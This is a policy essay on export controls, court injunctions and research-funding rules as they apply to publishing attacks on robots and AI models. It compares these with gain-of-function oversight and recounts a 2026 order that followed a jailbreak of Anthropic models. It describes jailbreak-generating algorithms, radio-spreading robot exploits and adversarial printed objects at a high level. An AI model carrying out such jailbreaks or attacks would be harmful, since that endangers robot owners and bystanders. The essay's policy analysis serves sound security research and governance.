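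The exception also doesn't apply, in any country, if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item against a computer system without the permission of its owner or operator. This made the owner's permission, which the 2013 definition had left out, part of the American rule.

Published software and know-how remain outside the rule. So does know-how shared for disclosure or incident response, whether or not the recipient is a government.

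The bureau expected about 170 extra licence applications a year nationwide, far fewer than the 1,000 that Symantec alone had predicted under the 2015 draft. It based 120 of these on actual shipments of related goods in 2020. The other 50 were closer to a guess. The bureau assumed about $6.7 billion of relevant exports at $40,000 a shipment, or about 168,000 shipments, and assumed that 0.03% of them would need a licence.

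It put the total cost of the paperwork at $2,520 a year. That covers about half an hour of form-filling per application, but not the larger cost of working out whether a licence is needed. Davis Wright Tremaine wrote that licence requirements had increased "only moderately", but warned that compliance costs could rise significantly. A violation can bring up to 20 years in prison, so an independent researcher without a lawyer might reasonably avoid any work that could require a licence.

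### Did spyware sales fall?

The evidence on spyware sales comes from a handful of discouraging cases. Cristin Goodwin of Microsoft told the House hearing that Italy had given Hacking Team a licence under the new controls. Emails stolen from the company and leaked showed that it had sold its software to Ethiopia and Sudan.

This case is weaker than it first appears, because Goodwin opposed the controls and didn't date the sales. The European rules had been in force only since the start of 2015, so some of the sales may have come earlier. But the case still shows that a licensing system depends on the government that runs it, since Italy had the power to refuse and chose not to.

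Hinck reports that European companies' sales to Middle Eastern dictators kept coming to light, which led the European Union to start revising its export law. Israel isn't a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement but adopts its controls automatically. In 2016 it tried to define intrusion software more strictly, but within months it loosened its licensing instead. China isn't a member either, and Ruohonen and Kimppa doubt that the controls can do much while buyers can turn to suppliers outside the arrangement.

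None of this proves that the controls failed. If an official refuses a licence, or a company drops a sale because it expects a refusal, there is no sale for journalists to uncover through leaked emails. The controls may have stopped some sales, but their supporters can't cite a measured decline.

### Did research suffer?

Most of the testimony about harm to research was a prediction about an American rule that never took effect, but two of the examples at the hearing had already happened. A US company had withdrawn from a long-established security research conference in Japan, and Symantec was holding back a product in one country while its lawyers studied the local rules. Although both examples came from companies that opposed the controls, they are more persuasive than forecasts because they describe specific decisions.

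Mulholland said that more than half of the vulnerabilities reported to VMware in 2015 came from people or organisations in Wassenaar countries, and that most of these reports would have needed a licence. He meant to show how much the company could lose. But the European controls were already in force that year, and small European firms had still sent VMware their findings, sometimes with exploit code. These firms may have decided that the controls didn't apply to them, or they may not have known the controls existed.

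That is only weak evidence against a severe chilling effect in Europe, because Mulholland gave no figure for an earlier year, and the total would include reports from the United States, which had no such control. A company also can't count the reports that researchers were too frightened to send. At most, the evidence suggests that legal uncertainty led some large companies to hold back, while small researchers seem to have carried on much as before.

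### Lessons for drafting

The 2013 definition described a technique, and because attackers and defenders use the same techniques, it covered both. A definition based on end use avoids this problem because it depends on what the recipient will do and whether the target's owner has agreed. The 2021 US rule came much closer to this approach.

But an end-use test needs an identifiable recipient. An official can ask what a ministry intends to do with a spyware console, but can't ask everyone who might download a paper what they intend to do with it. End use therefore works well as a basis for controlling sales and private transfers, but poorly for controlling publication.

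A rule that has to describe a technology can do so more carefully than the intrusion software control did. In 2013 the members also added a control on systems for monitoring internet traffic, which covers only equipment that performs every function on a list, on a network of national scale. The functions include searching by personal details, such as an email address, and mapping a person's contacts. Few legitimate products do all of them. The Commerce Department included both controls in its 2015 draft, and the one on monitoring systems drew far fewer comments.

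The first version of any such rule should include an exemption for disclosure. Without one, a researcher who responsibly tells the manufacturer in private can face more legal risk than one who publishes everything. The exemption should also cover researchers' early discussions with each other, before anyone knows whether a fix is possible.

Drafters also need to show the text of a control to people who do the work it would regulate. The American committees approved a description of a narrow control, and the problems became obvious only when security researchers read the text itself. Those researchers and their employers have their own interests, so human rights groups, who knew how buyers were using the spyware, had to take part in the discussion too. Ruohonen and Kimppa therefore recommend wide consultation. They also recommend using terms that computer scientists already use.

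The timing of consultation matters as much as who takes part. The Commerce Department's 60 days of public comment exposed the main faults and kept a bad rule out of American law. But the comment period came 17 months after the international agreement, when correcting the text required the consent of 40 other states.

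## Could a government stop a robot attack from being published today?

In the United States, a researcher who finds a way to attack a robot can almost certainly publish it, unless they have promised to keep it secret. Export law is the most obvious way to stop them, since it covers know-how as well as goods, but it exempts published material. It gives the government more power over sharing before publication, such as sending working code to a colleague abroad. That power depends largely on whether the attack falls under the intrusion software controls, which governments wrote with spyware in mind.

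### Are attacks on robots intrusion software?

The states defined intrusion software as software that evades a device's monitoring or protections and either interferes with data or makes the device run instructions from outside. The controls cover tools for generating, commanding or delivering such software, and know-how for developing it.

A working exploit for one robot model (Case A) often fits this definition, but only if the robot has protections to defeat. The definition limits "protective countermeasures" to techniques for the safe execution of code, such as sandboxing. Anyone on the Vision 60's internal Wi-Fi could steer it without a password, so an attacker had no such countermeasure to defeat. The argument that an attack uses intrusion software is therefore weaker when the robot's security is worse.

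Case B, an attack that spreads by radio, is the most likely to involve a controlled tool. A licensing officer could reasonably say that a program that carries an exploit from one robot to the next "delivers" intrusion software, and that a program for steering the captured robots is for "command and control". An American researcher could still send either program to Unitree to get the flaw fixed, because the US licence exception allows disclosure to private companies in China. But the Bureau of Industry and Security treats companies that make or sell items on Wassenaar's munitions list as part of the government. If a Chinese robot maker also sold weapons, the researcher could explain the flaw to it but would need a licence to send the tool.

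The text of export law supports arguments on both sides for Case C, an algorithm that finds jailbreaks. It defines a program as a sequence of instructions that a computer can execute, or that someone can convert into such a form. A robot's planner converts English sentences into commands for a computer, so a jailbreak could count as a program. A jailbreak also gets past a safeguard and makes the robot follow a stranger's instructions. If that makes a jailbreak intrusion software, RoboPAIR is a tool for generating it. The argument would be stronger for an algorithm that defeated RoboGuard, because RoboGuard inspects a robot's plans much as a security program monitors a computer.

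But a language model normally follows outside instructions. A jailbreak changes which requests the model carries out, without changing the execution path of the program that runs it. The model's refusals come from training, which is hard to describe as a technique for executing code safely. Few people would call a jailbreak prompt software. The argument against control seems stronger to me, although a jailbreak that made a robot send out its camera images would at least meet the requirement about taking data.

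The argument for control is weakest in Case D, the printed object, because paper isn't software and a pattern that makes a robot drop things neither takes data nor runs instructions. A lawyer might argue that a program for designing leaflets like the Taiwanese one generates intrusion software, since that leaflet's printed words did act as instructions. That argument still requires treating the leaflet as software. No court or export authority appears to have ruled publicly on Case C or Case D, so export law is least certain for the two kinds of attack that are hardest to repair.

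### What American law exempts

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), the exemption for published papers and code also covers material that an author shares privately with conference organisers or people doing fundamental research, as long as the author intends it to become public.

The fundamental research exclusion protects the work that comes before publication. This matters to laboratories like Bratus's, where talking to foreign students can count as an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* defines it as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely. The researchers must also not have accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. Research that journals reject can still qualify, according to the Bureau's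 *Deemed Exports FAQs*. The exclusion doesn't cover controlled equipment or research conducted outside the United States, according to the University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs*.

The table shows when the exclusion lapses, assuming that the attack involves controlled know-how or software.

| What a researcher in the United States does | Does the exclusion apply? |
|---|---|
| Discusses the work with foreign students and plans to publish all of it | Yes |
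| Delays publication briefly to protect a patent | Yes |
| Lets a sponsor check that the paper doesn't reveal the sponsor's own secrets | Yes |
| Gives a sponsor or robot maker a veto over publication | No, until the veto ends |
| Agrees to keep foreigners off the team | No |
| Does the work for a client who wants the results kept private | No |
| Publishes the paper but decides to withhold the working code | Yes for the paper, no for the code |
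| Volunteers the paper for government review | Yes, once it comes out in line with the review |

The condition about foreigners on the team comes from Berkeley Lab, a US government research laboratory, and the others from the bureau's rule.

Withholding code is often the responsible choice in Cases C and D, but researchers who do so may have to check export law before sharing it with a foreign laboratory that is working on a defence. The exemption for vulnerability disclosure might not help them, because there may be nobody responsible for fixing a general algorithm.

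In practice, the licence exception removes much of this problem. It lets a Chinese student who isn't acting for the Chinese government receive controlled material in an American laboratory that the same student usually couldn't receive in China. An Iranian student would need a licence in either place.

The rule is less clear about the 90 days that security researchers customarily give a manufacturer before publishing. It allows a temporary delay for patents but doesn't mention one for repairs. Researchers who choose to wait but remain free to publish are probably safe. Those who sign a confidentiality agreement to collect a bounty may not be, at least until the agreement expires.

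The Commerce Department could also narrow these exemptions without a vote in Congress, because they are regulations. It already excludes some encryption code, and in 2020 it excluded certain files for 3D-printing guns, even when somebody posts them online. A similar exclusion for robot exploits would almost certainly face a court challenge.

### Europe and China

The European Union's Regulation 2021/821 covers exports of dual-use items from all member states. It has the same controls on intrusion software as the Wassenaar list, including the exemption for vulnerability disclosure. Its exemptions for know-how "in the public domain" and "basic scientific research" are narrower than the American ones.

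Basic scientific research is work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles, without a specific practical aim. Many attack papers would have trouble qualifying, because breaking into a robot is a practical aim. Know-how is in the public domain once it "has been made available" without restrictions on passing it on, but this definition doesn't settle whether a researcher needs a licence to make it available in the first place. Under the regulation, putting controlled know-how online for people outside the EU is an export. The Dutch government took the strict view, that a licence is needed before publication, when it required one for a paper about a virus. No EU court appears to have settled the question for computer security.

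European researchers have more freedom in other ways. They can usually share dual-use know-how with colleagues in other member states without a licence, and EU law has no general equivalent of the American rule about sharing it with a foreigner in the same laboratory. But a government can require a licence for surveillance tools that aren't on the control list if a buyer may use them for repression. That could apply to a program for secretly watching people through hijacked vacuum cleaners.

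China can stop publication much more directly. Its rules on software flaws, in force since September 2021, generally forbid researchers to publish details of a flaw before the manufacturer has a fix. They also forbid publishing tools made to exploit flaws, or sharing details of unpublished flaws with anyone abroad except the product's maker. A researcher in China is therefore less free to publish an attack on a Unitree robot than an American who buys the same model.

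### The June 2026 order

In June 2026 the US government responded to a jailbreak by using export law to restrict the AI models involved, but not the publication of the jailbreak. Anthropic had released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

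On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order covered foreigners in the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a letter that gave no details of the security concern. The company couldn't check its users' nationality quickly, so it shut off both models for everyone.

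Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which notifies a particular company that it needs a licence and takes effect without public consultation. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two legal grounds for the letter. The first was a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to put interim controls on emerging technologies. The department had never used this power before, according to an expert cited in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The second was a rule that lets the department require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

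Both grounds require an export, and it isn't clear that there was one. Someone who uses a model over the internet sends it text and receives text back, but the model stays on the company's servers. Mayer Brown notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bureau didn't already have that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued, but the department withdrew the order by the end of the month, leaving a court little reason to decide the question.

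A robot maker might not be able to use that objection. The smaller version of Gemini Robotics 2 runs on the robot itself, so anyone who ships the robot abroad also exports the model. The department would still have to show that export law covers the model.

Security experts protested almost at once. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter that had more than 80 signatures on 14 June and nearly 150 two days later, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). SC Media reported that the signatories argued the jailbreak only allowed a security review of code, which other models could also do. Anthropic later found that every model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration, including the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. The company had an interest in this result, but Katie Moussouris, who had seen Amazon's findings,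 also said the prompts supported defensive work. Stamos feared a precedent against using American models for defensive research.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff to use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5 remained restricted, even though it has more safeguards. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, citing the bureau's evaluation of the risks "now presented" (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 returned to general use the next day.

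By then, Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to future models. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and hadn't needed to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

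The order controlled access to two models. It did not require a licence to describe the jailbreak, and Anthropic discussed the jailbreak publicly the same evening. But the order could have discouraged research. Foreign security researchers lost a tool, and developers learned that one reported jailbreak could take a product off the market for weeks, which might make a robotics company less willing to let outsiders test its models.

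The order also had no effect on foreign models. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) points out that the next day the Chinese company Z.ai released a model anyone could download, and advertised access without borders. An order to an American robotics company would likewise do nothing about a weakness in a Chinese robot.

### Asking researchers to wait

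A government can avoid many of these legal problems by asking for restraint. For example, OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners after a government request, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts communications, reportedly made a broader request later in 2026. Two anonymous sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the agency's request, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reports the request but says it is unclear whether every company complied.

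In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that they had separately found weaknesses in widely used cryptography, told the government, and consulted it about what to disclose. They were restricting access to the findings and withholding their methods. But they did not mention a pause, and they endorsed the view that slowing legitimate research wouldn't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

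The same Reuters sources said the NSA is considering stricter measures, including security clearances for sensitive work and a first look at significant findings. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be legal requirements. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make such decisions. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, replied that foreign companies would do the research themselves. One source said the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, while by some estimates Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones.

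Asking researchers not to publish can work when a few large companies do most of the research and need the government's goodwill. The NSA could ask Google DeepMind to hold back a paper about attacking its robot models, and the company might agree. But most research on robot attacks comes from universities, small security firms and individuals in several countries, who would be much harder to reach.

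The NSA tried to restrain scattered researchers in the 1970s and 1980s. In July 1977 J. A. Meyer, an NSA employee writing as a private individual, warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that publishing cryptography papers could break arms export law. The institute had scheduled a symposium with several important papers on the subject, according to *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982). The researchers presented their work anyway.

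The agency then asked Congress for a law to limit publication, and turned to voluntary review when that failed, according to The Encryption Compendium. A study group of the American Council on Education proposed that authors and journals seek the NSA's approval before publishing. A committee advising the National Science Foundation opposed this as a "direct and serious threat" to the foundation's support for basic research, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A 'threat' to free research*. The mathematician Susan Landau also objected, in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*, that her field had until then been free from such restraint. A law review note, *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, later called the voluntary system a failure.

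Officials also had some binding powers. They applied export rules to talks at open scientific meetings inside the United States because foreigners might attend (National Academies, *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*, 1996). A 1951 law, still in force, lets the government order an inventor who applies for a patent to keep the invention secret, even if the government paid for none of the work. In 1978 it gave such an order to George Davida, a computer scientist who had designed an encryption device, but lifted it after protests. The law has little effect on a robot researcher who never applies for a patent.

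### Can a court stop publication?

Public bodies and manufacturers have sometimes persuaded judges to stop security researchers from publishing. In August 2008, three MIT students planned to give a talk at the DEF CON security conference on weaknesses in the fare cards of Boston's public transport authority. The authority sued two days before the talk, and a federal judge issued a ten-day order blocking it.

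The order did little to keep the information secret. Conference staff had already given the slides to attendees, and the authority put the students' confidential report into the public court record. A second judge refused to extend the order, but by then the students had lost their chance to give the talk. The authority had relied on a law against sending harmful code to computers, and the judge thought that speaking to an audience probably didn't violate it. He therefore didn't have to decide whether the order violated the students' right to free speech.

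A British injunction in 2013 lasted much longer. Researchers from Birmingham and Nijmegen had found weaknesses in Megamos Crypto, a system that stops a car from starting without the right key. They told the chip's maker about nine months before they planned to publish, but Volkswagen went to court to stop the paper. The researchers had worked out the secret algorithm from another company's software, and the High Court judge thought this software probably came from a misuse of confidential information. He weighed academic free speech against the risk of car theft and blocked publication until a full trial. After a settlement, the paper appeared in August 2015 with one sentence removed.

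A robot maker could make a similar claim against a researcher who used leaked documents or stolen software. It would have more trouble stopping someone who bought a robot and took it apart, because trade secrets law in Britain and the EU generally allows people to study products they lawfully own unless a contract forbids it.

American courts are especially reluctant to impose a prior restraint, an official ban on speech before publication. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War, because the government hadn't justified stopping them. A judge did block a magazine article about the design of the hydrogen bomb in 1979, but the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. The government would have a much harder time arguing that a paper on attacking a robot vacuum, or even a humanoid robot,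 was as dangerous as the hydrogen bomb article.

The case closest to robot attacks involved Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student who wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper explaining it. Officials told him he needed an export licence. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled, two to one, that his source code was speech. It also found that the licensing system gave officials too much discretion and didn't provide for prompt court review. But the court withdrew this ruling so that more judges could hear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before they decided it. The reasoning is still influential, although no court has to follow it.

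Working code has less protection than an explanation. In 2001 another appeals court upheld an order against a website that had posted a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs. It accepted that the program was partly speech but allowed the restriction because of what the program could do. On that reasoning, a judge with legal grounds to act might ban a working exploit for a robot but not the paper about it. An attack that consists of a printed pattern would be much harder to separate from the paper that shows it. No American court appears to have considered such a case.

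## What does the history of gain-of-function policy teach?

American courts rarely let the government stop a paper from being published, and the government has mostly controlled research on dangerous germs by choosing which experiments to fund. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties, and the rules cover experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous. Officials have rewritten those rules repeatedly since 2012, so their history is a good record of how different ways of choosing projects for review have worked. How much that history matters for robots depends on whether an attack on a robot resembles an altered virus.

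### Two papers about bird flu

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that sometimes infects people but doesn't pass easily between them. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported altering it to spread through the air between ferrets, whose airways resemble human ones. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), a study by Congress's auditors, cites an argument in favor of the experiments, which is that they identified the kinds of mutation that might let the virus evolve naturally to spread among people. The worry was that someone could use the same information to make such a virus.

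The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a committee of outside experts, to review both papers. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals Science and Nature publish the conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the work. The board could only advise, but the journals held off publishing. Flu researchers also voluntarily stopped such experiments, at first for 60 days, and didn't resume until January 2013, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

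The plan to redact the papers was hard to carry out because public health laboratories wanted the details to watch for dangerous mutations, and nobody had a system for deciding who should receive them. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 thought it would be hard to set one up quickly and favoured full publication. In March the board read revised versions of the papers and reversed its recommendation, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The revised versions explained the danger more clearly, including the fact that none of the ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air had died. The board had also heard more about how the results could help surveillance.

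The Dutch government also decided that sending the revised paper to an American journal was an export of controlled know-how, so Fouchier needed a licence. He applied under protest, received it in April, and published in June. His employer, Erasmus Medical Center, challenged the requirement. In 2013 a Dutch court sided with the government, finding that the work was too practical to count as basic scientific research. An appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, without settling whether sending such a paper abroad requires a licence.

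Both reviews came too late for any good choice, because the viruses already existed, several people knew how to make them, and Fouchier had described his results at a conference. Later American policies therefore tried to review experiments before they began. A researcher who withholds an object that confuses many robots (Case D) would face the same problem as redaction, since somebody has to decide which companies and laboratories may have it.

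### Lists, a pause and a framework

The table shows what brought a project under each set of American rules.

| Rules | What brought a project under them | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 and 2014 policies | One of 15 listed agents or toxins, and one of seven listed effects | Review and a plan to reduce the risk |
| 2014 pause | Influenza, SARS or MERS virus, and an expected increase in spread or severity | No new federal funding |
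| 2017 framework | An expected pathogen that people had enhanced and that was likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent | Review by the health department before funding |
| 2024 policy | A longer list of agents with listed effects, or expected pandemic potential | Review, strictest for pandemic potential |
| 2025 order | Possible "dangerous gain-of-function" research | Suspension |
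| 2026 policy | Any biological agent, one of seven outcomes, and possible serious harm to society | A funding ban, or independent review in less certain cases |

The policy of March 2012 introduced "dual-use research of concern" as a category for federal funding and tied it to a list of 15 pathogens and toxins. A companion policy in 2014 required universities to set up committees to identify such research. Researchers can easily tell whether a list applies to them, because they know which germs they work with, but it doesn't cover anything its drafters left off. Neither the SARS nor the MERS virus was on the list, yet in October 2014 the government paused funding for experiments expected to make either of them, or influenza, more dangerous. The Scientist connected the pause with several safety lapses at federal laboratories.

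The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adopted a new framework. It replaced the list with a test based on what a project was likely to produce. Funding agencies referred a project to an HHS committee if they "reasonably anticipated" that it would create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen with pandemic potential. The committee's advice was not binding, according to The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*.

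The committee had reviewed only three proposals by January 2023 and had received four referrals in total by July 2025. All four came from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, which supported some 200 to 300 projects a year on the agents covered by the older list. GAO reports that three of the four referred projects went ahead after researchers changed them or removed parts, and that the fourth received no funding.

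Most research on a dangerous germ doesn't make it more dangerous, so those figures don't prove that officials missed dangerous work. The count of four also understates the framework's influence. NIH's infectious disease institute could let researchers remove an experiment that required a referral instead of going to the committee. Experiments removed at that stage aren't in the count.

But outsiders had no way to check. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) found the policy unclear about how the department reviewed and approved proposals. GAO asked the department to define "reasonably anticipated" and to publish more about the reviewers and their methods, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research*. By December 2025 the department had done neither. It was reporting to the White House on the number of high-risk projects, their dangers and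 the precautions taken, but the public did not get these reports. Officials at one agency told GAO that they didn't publish such information because nobody required them to.

The 2017 framework also concentrated on pathogens that were both highly transmissible and highly virulent. The advisory board warned that this focus could lead officials to overlook some risky research, according to the Washington Examiner's *Advisers call for greater NIH oversight of pathogens including coronavirus*. Covid kills a small share of the people it infects, but Zimmer and Mueller (2022) point out that it still devastated the world because it spread so widely.

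The framework also applied only to federally funded work. When critics questioned a Boston University experiment on the Covid virus in 2022, university officials replied that the rules did not cover it because it had received no federal money, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*. A rule tied to funding can therefore miss a project even at a university that receives a lot of public money.

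### A policy replaced before anyone could test it

The Biden administration tried to correct these faults in May 2024. Its policy merged the older rules for listed agents with the newer ones for pandemic pathogens. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that more studies would need special review, though fewer than under the previous year's draft. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter controls, gave the policy an A minus. He told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that it was clearer than the old guidance, but he was disappointed that the public would still learn little about risky projects.

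Agencies had a year to prepare, but on 5 May 2025, as that year was ending, President Trump ordered a replacement within 120 days and told them to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. The replacement took more than 14 months. The American Society for Microbiology responded to the order in *Pausing Research Not a Path to Better Biosafety & Biosecurity* (2025), saying that new guidance should help researchers detect and treat disease, not impede them.

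Unlike the long argument about definitions, the suspension had practical effects. NIH stopped 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to a Science article translated into Chinese in 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Tuberculosis spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it, so specialists don't usually expect it to cause a sudden pandemic. Some of the other projects studied the antibodies that people make against deadly viruses and didn't use a pathogen directly.

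### What the 2026 policy does

On 20 July 2026, the United States Government (2026) approved a policy that replaces all earlier ones. A project counts as dangerous gain-of-function research only if it meets both parts of the policy's definition.

The first part is about what happens to the germ. The project must seek, achieve or carry "a substantial risk of achieving" at least one of seven outcomes:

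- making the agent more harmful
- weakening immunity or a vaccine against it
- making it resist treatment or escape detection
- making it hardier or better at spreading
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making a population of people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an agent that is extinct or eradicated

A footnote adds mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules that natural life uses.

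The second part requires that the research be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals or a large loss of farm trade. These consequences may include an "information hazard", so harm from publishing a method can count. This requirement is supposed to keep ordinary microbiology out of the ban, because changing the hosts of a harmless bacterium would meet only the first part.

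Federal agencies may not fund research that meets both tests, in the United States or abroad. They may fund "potential" dangerous research, which could result in one of the seven outcomes, but only after an independent body has reviewed it. The reviewers must make sure that the project, after any changes, is not dangerous gain-of-function research, rather than decide whether a dangerous experiment is worth the risk.

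The difference between the two categories is unclear. A project is dangerous if it has a "substantial risk" of one of the outcomes, and potentially dangerous if experts would expect the outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood". The policy gives no figures for either. It also says the benefit of developing treatments "should be weighed" against the possible harm, but doesn't explain how that benefit affects a flat ban.

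### Signatures at every level

The lead researcher must first decide whether a proposal falls into either category and confirm the decision in writing. If it might, a university committee of at least five qualified members helps the researcher analyse the risks and benefits. The university must separately confirm that someone has checked each life-science proposal, and a named official certifies that the application is truthful. The funding agency then looks for cases that the researcher and university missed.

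A single review body serves the whole government. Its members include officials and specialists in fields from microbiology to law enforcement, and the government must publish their names. The body should give its advice within 90 days, or within 30 in an emergency, and report publicly each year. It may check up to a quarter of researchers' statements that their work raises no concern. These rules address several of the complaints about secrecy, but the agencies themselves set up the body. The agencies also still make the final funding decision, according to CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance.

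After funding begins, a researcher whose project unexpectedly starts to look dangerous must stop at once and tell the university and the agency within 24 hours. Researchers and universities that break the rules can lose their current grants and become ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years. The policy also makes compliance material to payment under the False Claims Act, which lets the government sue for three times its losses. Even an honest failure to recognise dangerous research can bring penalties.

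Agencies may not fund life-science research in a "country of concern", or research elsewhere abroad by institutions or individuals on a government list. In other countries with weak oversight, they must assess the risk and the institution's ability to manage it before funding research that could threaten health or security.

The policy places few restrictions on three large areas. Private research remains legal, although a university that takes federal life-science money must report any dangerous or potentially dangerous work that others pay for. Purely computational research is allowed even if it designs a new agent, unless it involves a foreign entity of concern, but the rules apply once somebody plans to make the agent. Researchers also don't need the government's permission to publish, though the policy suggests that journals consider closer review, and a plan for reducing a project's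 risks may limit what the team shares. ASPR's official summary, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, states that the policy is not meant to impede publication. A proposal to license papers about robot attacks would therefore go further than even the strictest American policy on dangerous biology, which mainly controls experiments.

### Supporters and critics

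NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, is the policy's most prominent supporter. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), he praises its enforcement and independent assessments. In a newspaper article, he compared the old system to letting agencies mark their own homework. That is a fair criticism of the 2017 framework, which depended on agencies to refer projects they wanted to fund.

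The American Society for Microbiology, which represents many of the affected researchers, supports oversight in principle. But ASM (2026) objects that the definitions are broad, the penalties are high and the line between the two categories is ambiguous. It expects the policy to obstruct work on future outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, argued for spending on safer facilities and training instead, in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

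People who wanted stricter rules have doubts too. Lipsitch told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that agencies could apply the policy in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the policy is meant to discourage infectious disease research generally. She also points out that scientists often do an experiment because they can't predict how it will turn out, which complicates any rule based on expected results.

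Some specialists in hospital infections question the need for another layer of review. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), the consultant Brenna Doran asks which gap the new committee fills. Part of the answer is that nobody outside the government could tell how well the old committee worked, but that doesn't explain why the new rules need to cover so much more research.

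The tuberculosis projects are the critics' best evidence, but officials suspended them under the 2025 order, and the new body could still release them. Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the suspension would end once the body and detailed guidance were in place. The policy set deadlines of 90 days for the body and 120 days for the guidance, though elsewhere it allows 180 days for the guidance. By early December, the temporary suspension had lasted 18 months and the 90- and 120-day deadlines had passed, but neither the body nor the guidance seemed to have been announced.

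### Choosing what to review

Each way of selecting projects has a counterpart in robot security. A list of agents would become a list of robots or AI models, which would be easy to apply but soon out of date, because companies release new models far more often than new pandemic viruses emerge. A list of experiments would become a list of techniques, and the controls on intrusion software have already shown that such a list can restrict defenders as well as attackers.

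A rule based on expected consequences is more flexible. It could exempt research on a flaw that leaks a floor plan from a vacuum cleaner and cover research on one that might make thousands of humanoids fall on people. But Gronvall's objection applies here too, because a researcher often doesn't know at the start whether a robot has a dangerous flaw. The owner of the DJI vacuum found one by accident.

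The biology rules also combine a vague definition with severe penalties. A researcher who might lose five years of funding will avoid projects that might be forbidden as well as those that clearly are. In robot security, some of the projects avoided for this reason would have led to repairs.

### Is an attack on a robot like an altered virus?

The case for treating research on attacking robots like dangerous pathogen research depends on six features of the pathogen research. The table compares a pathogen that spreads easily and causes severe disease with the four test cases.

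| Feature | Pathogen | Case A: flaw in one product | Case B: flaw that spreads by radio | Case C: jailbreak algorithm | Case D: confusing object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm spreads by itself | Yes | No | Yes, within limits | No | No |
| A release is irreversible | Yes | Mostly no | Mostly no | Partly | Partly |
| The experiment itself endangers outsiders | Yes | Rarely | Yes, without precautions | Rarely | Rarely |
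| Few laboratories can do it | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Public funding gives control | Largely | Little | Little | Some | Some |
| A fix is hard to find | Often | No | Usually no | Partly | Yes |

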